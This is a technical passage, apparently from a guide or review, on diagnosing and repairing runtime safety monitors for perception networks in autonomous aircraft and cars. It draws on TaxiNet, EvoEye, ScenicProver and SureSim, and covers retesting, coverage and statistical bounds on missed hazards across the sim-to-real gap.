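A good way to start is to plot the result of every run, safe or not, against each semantic feature in turn. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues did this for TaxiNet, which had broken its requirement in 45% of their random runs. VerifAI can also cluster runs, which is useful when there are too many features to inspect by eye, but Fremont's team had only six and didn't need it. TaxiNet had no monitor then, so they were explaining perception failures, but the method is the same for misses.

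TaxiNet worked well in the late morning and failed consistently in the early morning, when the light was dim. The aircraft also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along it. The airport map showed that another runway crosses there, and in the simulated images the crossing obscured the centreline and the edge markings.

The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 a.m., TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did worse under a clear sky. Plotting performance against cloud type alone would have combined these opposite effects and might have shown no difference.

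TaxiNet's poor results on clear afternoons were surprising because the images were bright, and it did very well at noon, the brightest time. When the researchers compared images from different times, they noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter. To test whether the shadow was the cause, they wrote a Scenic program with a clear sky and a fixed starting position that varied only the time of day, and ran it in X-Plane with and without shadows. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

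Removing a suspected cause gives better evidence than a plot against time of day, because many things change through the day, including the brightness and direction of the light. Engineers can test the causes of a miss this way by changing one feature at a time and keeping the rest fixed. With six features and five values each, this takes 30 runs, or 15 minutes at 30 seconds a run. If shortening the skid marks from 240 to 60 metres removes the perception error but leaves the monitor's score at 0.35, the marks cause the error and the monitor doesn't respond to them.

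Varying one feature at a time can miss causes that need two conditions together, such as the shadow, which needs both an afternoon and a clear sky. For each pair of features that seem to matter, testing a five-by-five grid of values takes another 25 runs.

### Retraining TaxiNet in 2020

Before repairing a monitor, engineers should consider repairing the perception network, since a better network leaves fewer hazards to catch. Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on new images, one from each randomly drawn starting condition, and kept the training set size and all training settings the same. They tested each retrained version in about as many runs as the original.

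| Version | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread (Halton) conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images of the problem areas | 86% | 0.5% |

The new images removed the effects of time and clouds but not the trouble at the crossing. For the last version, the researchers therefore drew half of the images, instead of a fifth, from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres. They also added images of the first 400 metres, where the network had difficulty too. This version rarely left the runway at the crossing but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. It did worse than the other retrained versions on the rest of the runway, probably because its training set was the same size but had fewer images of those parts.

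The researchers also tried adding images to an existing training set, which many engineers would do first with a list of failures. They took the version that met the requirement in 82% of runs, added 20% more images and continued training. It then met the requirement in 85% of runs with more random images, 82% with images from the conditions where a cross-entropy search had found failures, and 73% with images of the crossing alone.

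Fremont and colleagues call the remaining 14% failure rate clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, so TaxiNet would still need a monitor. It makes sense to retrain the network before fitting the monitor, because a monitor that has learned to raise an alarm on every clear afternoon will raise false alarms once the network can handle shadows.

### The TaxiNet monitors of 2021

In 2021, Torfah and colleagues used 500 X-Plane simulations to build a monitor for a version of TaxiNet that still failed on clear afternoons. At every time step, they recorded the information available to the monitor. They labelled the step safe if, after a prediction horizon of five steps, the aircraft met its 2.5-metre requirement in at least eight of the next ten steps.

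An algorithm learned a decision tree from these examples. The tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether it is after noon, that lead to "alarm" or "no alarm". Torfah and colleagues rejected methods that look for a monitor consistent with every example, because simulation data are noisy and even a coarse division of TaxiNet's features gives 6,144 combinations. They also weighted the learning to favour false alarms over misses. The resulting monitors raised more false alarms but missed fewer of the cases where the aircraft left the runway.

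At first, the monitor received only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and heading. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 p.m. in clear weather, and far fewer on very cloudy afternoons. This pattern matches the shadow problem that Fremont and colleagues had found by hand.

Even with this monitor, the aircraft left the runway in many simulations near the markers 1,000 feet (about 305 metres) down the runway. There, a long stretch of black skid marks covered the white centreline, and TaxiNet's estimates were wrong. The monitor had no input for skid marks, so Torfah and colleagues added one and let the monitor use the last ten time steps instead of only the current one. The new monitor raised an alarm after ten steps on the marks, and the fallback controller steered the aircraft back towards the centreline. When the marks ended, TaxiNet took over again.

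Torfah and colleagues show example runs of both monitors but don't give miss rates, so it isn't clear how many missed hazards remained. The simulator also supplied the skid-mark information without errors. A real aircraft would need a map of the marks or a second detector, and either could be wrong. Waiting ten steps also uses some of the time the fallback needs.

The problem with tyre marks could have been found earlier. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues included a tyre mark with adjustable position and appearance, but removed it because it had a negligible effect on TaxiNet. They drew a single mark on top of the runway, whereas the misses of 2021 came from a long stretch of marks that hid the centreline. The trouble they noticed in the first 400 metres may have had the same cause, since the 1,000-foot markers are in that range, but neither study tested this.

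### Threshold, training data or missing information

To find out which part of the monitor is at fault, engineers can first look at its score before each miss. In the earlier example, the score peaked at 0.35 and the threshold was 0.5. If 3% of safe runs also reach 0.35, lowering the threshold to that score would catch the miss with few false alarms. If 40% of them do, the score doesn't separate dangerous runs from safe ones, and a new threshold would mostly produce false alarms. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends concentrating such tests around known failures and safety limits, to measure how the monitor's signals change as a run goes from normal to unsafe.

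If the threshold isn't the problem, the next step is to find the safe runs whose monitor inputs are most similar to those in the miss. If even the closest ones are clearly different, the inputs contained enough information to detect the hazard. The monitor was probably trained on too few examples of this kind, which more data would fix, or it is too simple a model to learn from them, which would require a different type of monitor.

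When a miss and a safe run have nearly identical inputs, the monitor lacks the information to tell them apart. Suppose 100 runs take place on clear mornings and ten end in a breach because of skid marks. A monitor that uses only the time and weather must treat all 100 alike, so it either misses ten hazards or raises 90 false alarms. Retraining can only switch it between these two outcomes. Torfah and colleagues describe two ways to handle such contradictory examples before training. The first labels them all dangerous if any is, which gives a conservative monitor, and the second averages their robustness values.

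Monitors that read images have a similar problem with inherently ambiguous pictures. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) distinguish these from unfamiliar pictures. A network can learn to recognise a runway in unusual light from more examples, but more data won't settle whether a handwritten digit is a 4 or a 9 if a careful human reader could accept both. Weiss et al. generated ambiguous images of digits and clothes and tested 16 monitors on four kinds of difficult input. The monitors that were best at detecting ambiguity were worse at detecting corrupted, invalid and maliciously altered images, and vice versa.

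For retraining, Weiss and colleagues advise giving ambiguous images the lowest priority or leaving them out, because more training data can't prevent errors on them. If many misses come from ambiguous images, the vehicle needs another sensor or should slow down in those conditions.

### Counterexample-guided refinement and conformance testing

Engineers can automate part of the repair. Torfah and colleagues propose simulating the system with and without a candidate monitor, collecting the misses and false alarms, using them in the next round of learning, and repeating the cycle. The engineer can also choose the monitor's general form, such as a rule that compares some combination of speed and estimated cross-track error with a threshold, so that the algorithm only has to find the combination and the threshold.

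The cycle needs a rule for when to stop. Conformance testing provides one by comparing the monitor's verdicts on fresh runs with those of an ideal monitor, which the engineer can reconstruct afterwards because the simulation shows whether a breach followed. If the monitor is wrong in a share $\hat p$ of $N$ independent runs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its true error rate is at most

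$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

This is Hoeffding's inequality. With 600 runs and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.05, so a monitor that is wrong in 3% of the runs has a true error rate of at most 8%, with 95% confidence. Only whole runs count towards $N$, because neighbouring time steps in one run are nearly identical.

Repeating the test weakens this guarantee. If ten bad candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. An engineer who plans up to ten rounds can limit the chance of passing a bad candidate to 0.5% per round, which raises the number of fresh runs per round from 600 to about 1,060.

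Learning theory offers a related guarantee called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). With enough independent examples, the learned monitor's error is within ε of the error of the best monitor of its type, with probability at least 1 − δ. But the best monitor of that type may still be poor. For example, even the best monitor that doesn't use skid-mark data misses the hazards at the 1,000-foot markers. Both guarantees also hold only for the mixture of conditions in the scenario program.

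In the bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) tested a variation of the refinement method on a car that had to avoid a parked car, with braking as the fallback. In simple scenarios, the learned trees allowed very few collisions, and the share of runs with an alarm stayed stable. In more complex ones, the trees overfitted their training runs and raised alarms far more often than there were collisions to prevent. Cluitmans concludes that complex scenarios need another type of model.

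### Ensembles of monitors

Even a method with a PAC guarantee will occasionally produce a bad monitor, with probability up to δ. Torfah, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Monitor Ensembles for Operational Design Domains*, reduce this risk by learning many monitors from separate sets of simulations and letting them vote. They prove a bound on the expected error of a majority vote among $n$ monitors:

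$$\min_{0\le\gamma\le 1-\delta}\ 2\Big[L_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon+\delta+\gamma+e^{-\gamma^2 n}\big((1-\gamma)(L_{\text{opt}}+\varepsilon)+1\big)\Big]$$

Here $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the error of the best monitor of the chosen type, and γ is a free parameter chosen to minimize the bound. With more voting monitors, the exponential term shrinks and γ can be smaller.

The bound is loose. With an $L_{\text{opt}}$ of 2%, an ε of 3% and a δ of 5%, it is about 64% for 100 monitors and never falls below 20%, however many are added. A single monitor learned in the same way has an expected error of at most about 10%, since its error has a 95% chance of being at most 5% and can't exceed 100%. So the bound improves with more monitors, but it doesn't prove that a vote beats one monitor.

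Their experiment in CARLA is better evidence. A network estimated a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and a decision module could switch to a controller that received the true distance. The researchers had trained the network on a limited range of weather and times of day, so it made errors outside that range. They trained 100 decision trees, each on 50 simulations, to predict from 15 time steps of data whether the car would leave its lane or crash 10 steps later. The inputs included the rain, the height of the sun, radar readings and upcoming turns. Over 500 test simulations, the trees' combined vote had lower rates of both misses and false alarms than the average tree, and both rates fell as the ensemble grew from 10 trees to 100. Voting took longer with more trees, but the delay remained small.

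An ensemble can't make up for missing information. If none of the 100 trees receives skid-mark data, they will probably all miss the same hazard. Voting helps with errors that differ from one tree to the next, for instance because one happened to be trained on few rainy simulations.

### Interval hidden Markov models

A decision tree learns directly from the monitor's inputs and has no model of how the vehicle moves. Skurka and colleagues (2026) first learn such a model, an interval hidden Markov model, and calculate the risk from it. A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves between states with certain probabilities, while an observer receives only signals that depend on the state. For a taxiing aircraft, the states might be "on course", "drifting" and "off the centreline", and the signals might be noisy position readings. In the interval version, each probability of moving between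 states is a range.

The ranges start out wide and narrow as simulated runs come in. Each range has a strength, the number of samples it is based on. Suppose the chance of going from "drifting" to "off the centreline" in one step starts at 0 to 1 with a strength of ten samples. If the aircraft does this in 6 of 20 new cases, the usual update rule gives a range of 0.20 to 0.53. If it does so in 60 of 200, the range is 0.29 to 0.33.

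The monitor always uses the values within the ranges that give the highest risk. With an alarm threshold of 0.4 and an aircraft known to be drifting, it raises an alarm after 20 samples, when the risk could be as high as 0.53, but raises no alarm after 200. A lack of data therefore causes false alarms rather than misses. Skurka and colleagues prove that the estimated risk is never lower than an ideal monitor's if the true probabilities are within the ranges. They also prove that the monitor can calculate this estimate in time polynomial in the length of the observation sequence.

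To refine the model, the method uses conformance testing to measure how uncertain the monitor's decisions are, then collects more data for the parts of the model where the monitor does badly. Skurka and colleagues prove that the model converges to an optimal one with continued refinement. In their experiments, monitors learned directly from the same amount of data did not reach the method's level of safety and accuracy.

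The engineer must list the states and specify which moves between them are possible, for example from the laws of motion. If no state represents an aircraft on skid marks, the ranges may narrow around an average over marked and unmarked runway, and the real risk on the marks can lie outside those ranges. The proof then doesn't apply, and the monitor can miss the hazard even with a lot of data.

### EvoEye and search guided by the monitor's errors

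Refinement methods can waste simulations on conditions that the monitor already handles well. EvoEye (Cheng et al., July 2026) aims to avoid this by using the monitor's current errors to choose the next test cases. Its monitor reads the messages between modules of the Apollo driving system, such as detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the planned route and control commands. A small neural network uses the last five frames, a quarter of a second of driving, to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds. Each estimate takes about 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

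After each simulation, EvoEye compares the estimated risk $\hat y_i$ in each of the $n$ frames with a label $y_i$, which is 1 if a collision followed within three seconds and 0 if not. The run's score is the average error:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat y_i - y_i|$$

A high score can come from a miss or a false alarm, but misses tend to score lower. In the highway scenario, a run had about 400 frames on average, and in runs with a collision about 50 of them were labeled 1. A monitor that gives zero risk throughout such a run misses the collision completely, but its average error is only about 0.12. A monitor that gives a risk of 0.2 throughout a safe run has an average error of 0.2. An engineer looking mainly for misses could give the frames before a collision more weight in the score.

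To choose a new test case, EvoEye picks an earlier run at random and finds all the runs within 20% of each parameter's range from it. It adds the mean and standard deviation of their error scores, after normalising them. A high mean indicates that the monitor does badly throughout the region, while a high standard deviation indicates that small parameter changes affect the error a lot. EvoEye divides this sum by the highest sum for any run so far to get the probability of taking the next case from that region. Otherwise, it takes the case from anywhere in the scenario. For example, if the region's sum is 0.7 and the highest is 0.9, the probability is 78%.

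Every 20 runs, EvoEye retrains the monitor and recalculates all the scores, which keeps the search from getting stuck. Errors fall in regions the monitor has learned to handle, so the search returns to them less often. Cheng and colleagues call the method density-aware, but the formula doesn't count the runs in a region. It relies on errors falling as the monitor learns.

The researchers tested EvoEye with Apollo in CARLA on two scenarios. In one, six vehicles cut in, overtake and brake on a highway (20 parameters). In the other, Apollo crosses an intersection while five vehicles turn and cross (ten parameters). For each scenario, they collected 12 hours of random runs, trained the first monitor on six hours and kept the rest for setting thresholds and the final test. EvoEye then ran its search for another six hours. For comparison, they retrained the same monitor on six hours of random runs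 and on six hours from AVFuzzer, a genetic algorithm that looks for collisions.

The table gives recall, the share of dangerous frames in which the monitor raised an alarm, with thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 5%. The last two columns instead give the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that were correct. They are for a harder test made up of dangerous frames that the first monitor missed and safe frames from the same runs.

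| Extra training data | Recall, highway | Recall, intersection | F1 on earlier misses, highway | F1 on earlier misses, intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 64.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Random runs | 42.6% | 69.5% | 11.7 | 42.7 |
| Collision-seeking runs | 39.9% | 65.8% | 10.8 | 37.2 |
| Runs guided by the monitor's errors | 56.4% | 75.0% | 22.2 | 48.4 |

Even before the search, the monitor did better than the existing methods, the best of which reached a recall of 11.1% on the highway and 35.0% at the intersection. The first monitor scores zero in the table because the test consists of frames that it missed, so the fair comparison is with the other retrained monitors. With thresholds set for a false-positive rate of 1%, EvoEye led on the earlier misses by 13.2 points on the highway and 8.5 at the intersection. Searching for collisions was worse than sampling at random in most of these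 comparisons, probably because the monitor already recognised many of the collisions this search found.

The researchers set the thresholds on one set of runs and tested on another, so the actual false-positive rates differed from the target. Calculated from the published precision and recall, the rate at the intersection rose from about 4.8% before the search to about 6.2% after it, so some of the extra recall there came from raising more alarms. On the highway, the rate was about 7% both times. The area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, rose from 21.9 to 29.7 on the highway and from 71.8 to 77.4 at the intersection, so the monitor did get better at telling dangerous frames from safe ones.

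Cheng and colleagues also removed parts of EvoEye to see which mattered. Without the error scores, F1 on the ordinary test fell by 3.8 points on the highway and 3.3 at the intersection. Without the rule for choosing regions, it fell by 5.8 and 0.7 points. They also applied the same search to a simpler monitor that flags unusual messages. Its F1 went from 7.5 to 6.6 on the highway and from 27.2 to 28.7 at the intersection, so good examples help little if the monitor can't learn from them.

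The study covers one driving system. To use the method for a perception monitor, an engineer would replace the collision labels with labels from the miss formula.

### What retraining can break

Training on misses tends to make a monitor raise more false alarms. Even a low false-positive rate per frame can mean a false alarm in most safe runs, because a run has hundreds of frames. Cheng and colleagues' run-level precision and recall imply that EvoEye's first monitor, with its threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate per frame, raised an alarm in all 25 highway test runs with a collision and in 42 of the 50 safe ones. With the threshold set for 1%, it caught 21 of the 25 collisions and still raised an alarm in 30 safe runs. If every alarm triggered the brakes, the car would brake needlessly in most safe highway runs. Engineers should therefore count false alarms per run or per hour of driving,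 and add to the training data safe runs that closely resemble the misses.

A retrained monitor can also learn quirks of the simulator. Fremont and colleagues left drizzle out of the runs from the TaxiNet program because X-Plane seemed to draw rain only at settings of about 25% or more. The rain threshold in a decision tree trained on these runs is therefore arbitrary, yet it could determine whether an alarm sounds on a real runway. Monitors that read images can similarly learn to treat a certain type of computer-drawn shadow as a sign of danger. To check for this, engineers can run the old and new monitors on recordings of ordinary real drives. If the new one raises many more alarms, it has probably learned something that is true only in the simulator.

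Engineers should test a repaired monitor on misses they didn't use to repair it. If it catches 38 of the 40 misses used in the repair, it may have learned little beyond those 40 cases. It's better to hold back whole groups of similar misses, so that the monitor has seen no example of that cause, than to hold back ten of the 40 at random. A search often returns many near-copies of one miss, and a random split will put some copies in the training set and others in the test set.

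### A retest with fresh scenarios

A retest should measure whether the repair works on new cases, and whether it has cost anything elsewhere. With TaxiNet as the example, it could go like this:

1. Fix the monitor and its threshold, and write down the highest acceptable rates of misses and false alarms before running any tests.
2. Rerun all the old misses in shadow mode. If the monitor still misses them, the repair has failed. If it catches them, it has passed only the easiest test.
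3. Draw new random runs from the original scenario program, with new seeds, and run the old and new monitors on the same runs. If the new monitor catches all of 59 independent hazardous runs, its miss rate among hazards is below 5% with 95% confidence. The best retrained TaxiNet failed in 14% of its runs, so finding 59 hazards takes about 420 runs, or three and a half hours at 30 seconds each.
4. Compare the two monitors run by run. An overall improvement can hide a few hazards that the old monitor caught and the new one misses, and each of those needs its own diagnosis.
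5. Change something that was the same in all the training runs, such as the runway or the pattern of the skid marks. A monitor that has learned to recognise one stretch of one runway will fail here.
6. Search again for misses of the new monitor, with a different sampler from last time and a few runs in conditions that looked safe before.
7. Repeat the shadow runs that had an alarm with the fallback switched on, to check that it still prevents the breach and that the new false alarms do no harm.

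Only the random runs in step 3 can give a miss rate, but the search in step 6 is more likely to find a rare miss that 420 random runs would probably not include.

If the monitor fails, engineers can add the new misses to its training data, but the runs that revealed them are then no longer a fair test. The next version needs another fresh set of runs, and so does a version whose threshold an engineer has adjusted after looking at the results. Because simulations are slow, it helps to set aside computing time for several retests before the first repair.

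## How far coverage makes up for imperfect realism

After enough rounds of search and repair, a monitor may no longer miss any hazards in simulation. The value of that result depends on how much of the range of conditions the runs covered and how often the simulator's results differ from real ones. Engineers can increase coverage by using more computing time, but extra runs in the same simulator don't make it more realistic.

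### What coverage can mean

The simplest measure of coverage is the share of feature combinations tested. With five values for each of TaxiNet's six features, 3,000 runs cover at most 19% of the combinations. With ten values per feature, they cover at most 0.3%. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, list the arbitrary choice of how many values to use among the problems that limit the credibility of coverage targets.

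Covering every pair of values is less demanding. Within 3,000 runs, random sampling will almost certainly include every pair that the program allows. That is enough to expose the shadow problem, which requires only two conditions, afternoon and a clear sky, but it may not expose a miss that requires three or four conditions at once.

Another measure of coverage is the largest untested gap, the biggest region of the test space without a run. A grid with four values per feature takes 4,096 runs but tests only four starting positions along the runway, for example 250, 750, 1,250 and 1,750 metres. This grid would start no runs at the runway crossing between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where TaxiNet failed. A Halton sequence of 4,096 runs would start about 300 there, because each run gets its own starting position.

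Engineers can also measure how much of the scenario program's probability mass lies in the regions they have tested. It rains in a third of the TaxiNet program's runs, so a search confined to dry weather covers at most two thirds of the mass. This measure gives common conditions more weight, which suits estimates of how often misses happen. However, a search could cover 99% of the mass and leave out the 1% in which every miss occurs.

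Researchers use "coverage" in two other ways. Viswanadha and colleagues measure coverage by the width of the confidence interval for the failure rate. They describe halving the width as doubling the coverage, although halving it takes about four times as many runs. They calculate this measure only for Halton sampling, because the interval assumes random runs. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) defines coverage as how much of the variety of true failures the generated failures capture. This definition is closest to what an engineer wants to know about missed hazards, but using it requires knowing the true failures well enough to compare against them.

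All of these measures cover only the features in the scenario program. A search could score 100% on each of them without testing wind, night or other aircraft. Zhao and colleagues also point out that coverage shows which parts of the space the tests have exercised, but not how likely a crash is in a random scenario.

### What a search without misses supports

If a cross-entropy search finds 60 misses in 200 runs, that doesn't make the miss rate 30%, because the region the search sampled them from may hold half of the program's probability or a thousandth of it. Zhao and colleagues describe a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these improves safety less than fixing a few faults that often cause failures. A search that steers towards unusual conditions can likewise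 fill the error table with misses that hardly ever happen.

When a search finds no missed hazards, engineers can test the search by planting one. For example, they can disable the alarm whenever the aircraft starts in one 20-metre stretch of the runway crossing, which is 1% of starting positions, and repeat the search. If the search finds the planted miss in nine of ten attempts, it would probably have found a real one of similar size and shape. If it succeeds in only two, the original empty result is weak evidence that no such miss exists.

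Random sampling gives a proper bound. Let *p* be the probability that a run drawn from the scenario program contains a miss. The chance that 3,000 independent runs contain none is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

If 3,000 random runs contain no miss, engineers can state with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 would contain one. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, or 6.9 divided by it for 99.9% confidence. At 30 seconds a run, 3,000 runs take 25 hours on one computer. A limit of one in a million would take three million runs, or nearly three years.

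A limit on misses per run can make the monitor look better than it is, because most runs contain no hazard. If only 150 of the 3,000 runs were hazardous, the monitor had 150 chances to miss a hazard, and the limit on its miss rate among hazards is 2%.

The bound holds only for this simulator and this mixture of conditions. If a low sun occurs in 5% of the simulated runs but in 20% of real operation, and all the remaining misses happen in a low sun, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. Zhao and colleagues therefore define the failure rate over an operational distribution, which gives each scenario the probability it has in real use. Few developers have measured that distribution for their vehicles, so recalculating the bound for several plausible mixtures is worthwhile.

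### Adding the sim-to-real gap

The real miss rate *r* combines the simulated misses that also happen in reality with those that the simulator never shows:

$$r = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

Here *s* is the simulated miss rate, *a* is the share of simulated misses that are also real, and *b*, the hidden-miss rate, is the rate of real misses among cases with no miss in simulation.

Without measurements of *a* and *b* for perception monitors, we can use *a* = 62.5% (5 of 8 runs) and *b* = 6.7% (1 of 15) from the 2020 track study by Fremont and colleagues as stand-ins. If the simulated miss rate is 5%, these values give a real miss rate of about 9.5%, nearly twice as high. Misses that don't appear in simulation make up two thirds of the real rate.

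| Simulated miss rate | Simulated misses that are real | Hidden misses | Real miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.13% | 6.33% | 9.46% |
| 1% | 0.63% | 6.60% | 7.23% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 6.66% | 6.72% |

If *a* and *b* stayed the same, repairing the monitor until its simulated miss rate fell from 5% to 0.1% would lower the real rate only from 9.5% to 6.7%. But a repair that adds a skid-mark input would probably prevent some hidden misses too, so the real rate should fall further than the table shows. More simulated runs without a repair would only narrow the uncertainty about *s*, not lower the hidden-miss rate.

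These shares only illustrate the formula, because the car had no perception monitor and the researchers picked the cases by hand. Of the 15 real runs on cases that were safe in simulation, ten used cases chosen to be close to unsafe ones, including the only run that turned out unsafe. In a random sample, most cases that were safe in simulation would be further from unsafe ones. If only a tenth were that close, and the rest were always safe in reality, the hidden-miss rate would be 1% and the real rate about 4.1%, mostly from misses that the simulator had found.

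The data can't show which figure is nearer the truth. One unsafe run out of 15 gives an estimate of 6.7% for *b*, but the 95% upper limit is about 28%, even if the runs were independent. The comparison of PreScan with Pro-SiVIC gives 22% and the model-car study gives 29%, but both used difficult tests, so these values are probably too high for everyday driving.

To show directly that the hidden-miss rate is below 0.1%, a team would need 3,000 real runs of clean cases without a miss, which is as many as it would need without a simulator. Unless the team has another reason to believe that hidden misses are rare, it gains little from more simulation once the limit on *s* is well below the likely value of *b*.

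### Contracts and proofs in ScenicProver

Engineers can get a tighter bound from the same computing time by not simulating conditions in which they can prove that nothing goes wrong. ScenicProver, which Vin and colleagues first posted in November 2025 and have since revised, lets them do this. The engineer divides the system into components and writes a contract for each, stating a guarantee that must hold whenever a given assumption does. The evidence for a contract can be simulated runs from a Scenic program, a proof checked by Lean 4, or an outside source such as a manufacturer's specification. ScenicProver then combines the evidence into a bound for the whole system. When several contracts must all hold, it adds their failure probabilities and multiplies their confidence levels.

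In one case study, an automatic emergency braking system has to keep a car more than 5 metres behind the car in front, using the median of three distance readings. The radar is accurate to within 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, the laser is equally accurate when there is no rain or snow, and the camera's accuracy is not guaranteed. If the radar and the laser are both accurate, the median must be too, whatever the camera's reading. Vin and colleagues proved this, and the proof covered 35% of the scenes, so the simulations only had to test the other 65%.

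Using proven sensor guarantees, ScenicProver found after eight hours of simulation that the probability of keeping the distance was at least 94.59%. Without the guarantees, the tests had to cover every condition, and the lower bound after eight hours was 91.55%. Both bounds have 99.8% confidence. The version with guarantees exceeded 91.55% within 15 minutes.

More simulation would hardly have raised the 94.59% bound, which would probably be near 95.4% even with unlimited runs. In the conditions without guarantees, the distance estimate was off by more than 0.1 metres in 197 of 3,643 test runs, and Vin and colleagues also assumed that the brakes fall short in up to 1% of cases. The car may keep its distance more often than the bound, since a brief error of 0.2 metres breaks the perception contract without necessarily bringing the car too close.

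The second case study is a drone that flies along a wall in wind and has to stay more than a metre from the wall and the floor. It estimates its position from satellites and from a camera combined with motion sensors, and both are accurate to 0.3 metres in good reception and light wind. Proofs covered 53% of the scenes, which then needed no simulation. Without the proofs, eight hours of testing the whole system gave 1,752 runs without a failure and a lower bound of 99.61% on the success rate, with 99.9% confidence. With the proofs, 1,738 failure-free runs in the harder conditions and 1,980 scenes covered by the proofs counted as 3,718 successes, which raised the bound to 99.81% at the same confidence. The proofs therefore halved the upper limit on the failure rate, from 0.39% to 0.19%.

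Both case studies simulate their sensors with error models. The simulated radar, for example, takes the true distance and sometimes adds an error, more often when the car in front is narrow. The bounds therefore don't account for errors the modellers didn't foresee. Vin and colleagues state that the test results hold for the simulated system and leave the sim-to-real gap to future work. The proofs also rely on the manufacturers' specifications, which were hypothetical here.

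Neither system had a perception monitor, but the method suits monitors that use only the time and the weather, because their alarms are known before a run starts. Suppose such a monitor raises an alarm in 40% of TaxiNet's scenes, and a proof shows that the fallback is safe in all of them. Then 3,000 clean runs in the other 60% would count as 5,000 runs across all scenes, and the limit would fall from 0.1% to 0.06%. The hidden-miss rate would stay the same.

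Writing the proofs may become less of an obstacle. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the braking system's proofs by hand, but had the AI coding tool Claude Code write the drone's proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks each proof, so a faulty one doesn't count as evidence.

### Correcting simulated results with paired real runs

A team that can afford some real runs can use them to correct the simulated rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this for robot arms with a method called SureSim. They run *N* cases in simulation only, and *n* others both in simulation and in reality. For missed hazards, let *f* be 1 if a simulated run contains a miss and 0 if not, and let *y* be the same for the real run. One version of the estimate is

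$$\hat r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i)$$

The right-hand average is the correction, called the rectifier. It equals the share of paired cases with a hidden miss minus the share with a simulated miss that didn't happen in reality. On average, this method gives the same *r* as the formula with *a* and *b*, without estimating *a* and *b* separately.

Suppose 5% of 10,000 simulated runs contain a miss. In 200 cases run both for real and in simulation, 12 have a miss only in the real run and four have one only in simulation. The correction is 8/200, or 4 percentage points, so the estimated real rate is 9%, give or take 3.9 points. The 200 real runs alone would also give 9%, give or take 4.0 points. Here, the 10,000 simulations barely reduce the uncertainty because the simulated and real runs differ too often in which cases contain misses.

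*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula that gives the simulator less weight when it predicts reality poorly. In the example, the best weight would be about a half, and the margin would shrink to 3.6 points. *Sim2Val* shows that the gain depends on ρ, the correlation between simulated and real results. With unlimited simulations, the number of real runs needed falls by a fraction ρ². In the example, ρ is about 0.41, so simulation can replace at most a sixth of the real runs.

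The gain is much larger when the simulator closely follows reality. Luo and colleagues rebuilt recorded drives through intersections with a neural reconstruction simulator and compared how close the car came to other vehicles in the real and simulated drives. The correlation was 0.995. With 138 paired drives and 781 more simulated ones, they estimated the average distance as precisely as they could have with 807 real drives. For a walking robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the simulations barely helped. The researchers then trained a small network to predict the real result from the simulated one, which raised the correlation to 0.62.

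Badithela and colleagues found the same pattern. With 60 paired evaluations, SureSim saved more than 25% of the real trials when the correlation was 0.72 and more than 20% when it was 0.59. SureSim saved none when the correlation was about zero.

Two limits matter for missed hazards. The paired cases must be a random sample from the distribution of interest, so misses found by adaptive search can't serve as the sample. The methods also estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues name rare, severe failures as a gap for future work. If the real miss rate is 0.1%, 200 paired cases will probably contain no miss and no disagreement. The correction is then zero, but the data would still be consistent with a hidden-miss rate of 1.5%.

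*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends the approach to fine robot manipulation and builds the simulated copy of each real scene with Gaussian splatting. A fixed number of real runs may turn out to be too many or too few, so Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, show how to use simulator results in a betting method. In such methods, an imaginary gambler bets on each new result against a proposed value for the real rate. If the gambler's money ever grows 20-fold, the team can reject that value with 95% confidence. This guarantee holds whenever the team stops, so a track crew can check the results after every run and stop as soon as the evidence is clear.

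### Realism first or coverage first

Some researchers put realism first because an unrealistic simulator can hide misses. Lambertenghi and colleagues argue in their 2026 review that repeating simulations reduces sampling error but leaves systematic modelling errors in place, and that tests which share a modelling error don't count as independent evidence. If a simulator never draws glare, 3,000 clean runs reveal no more about glare than one. The review recommends finding out which differences between simulation and reality change test outcomes and fixing those, rather than pursuing realism everywhere. A better image may not change the vehicle's behaviour at all, while a small timing error can reverse the result of a test close to a braking limit.

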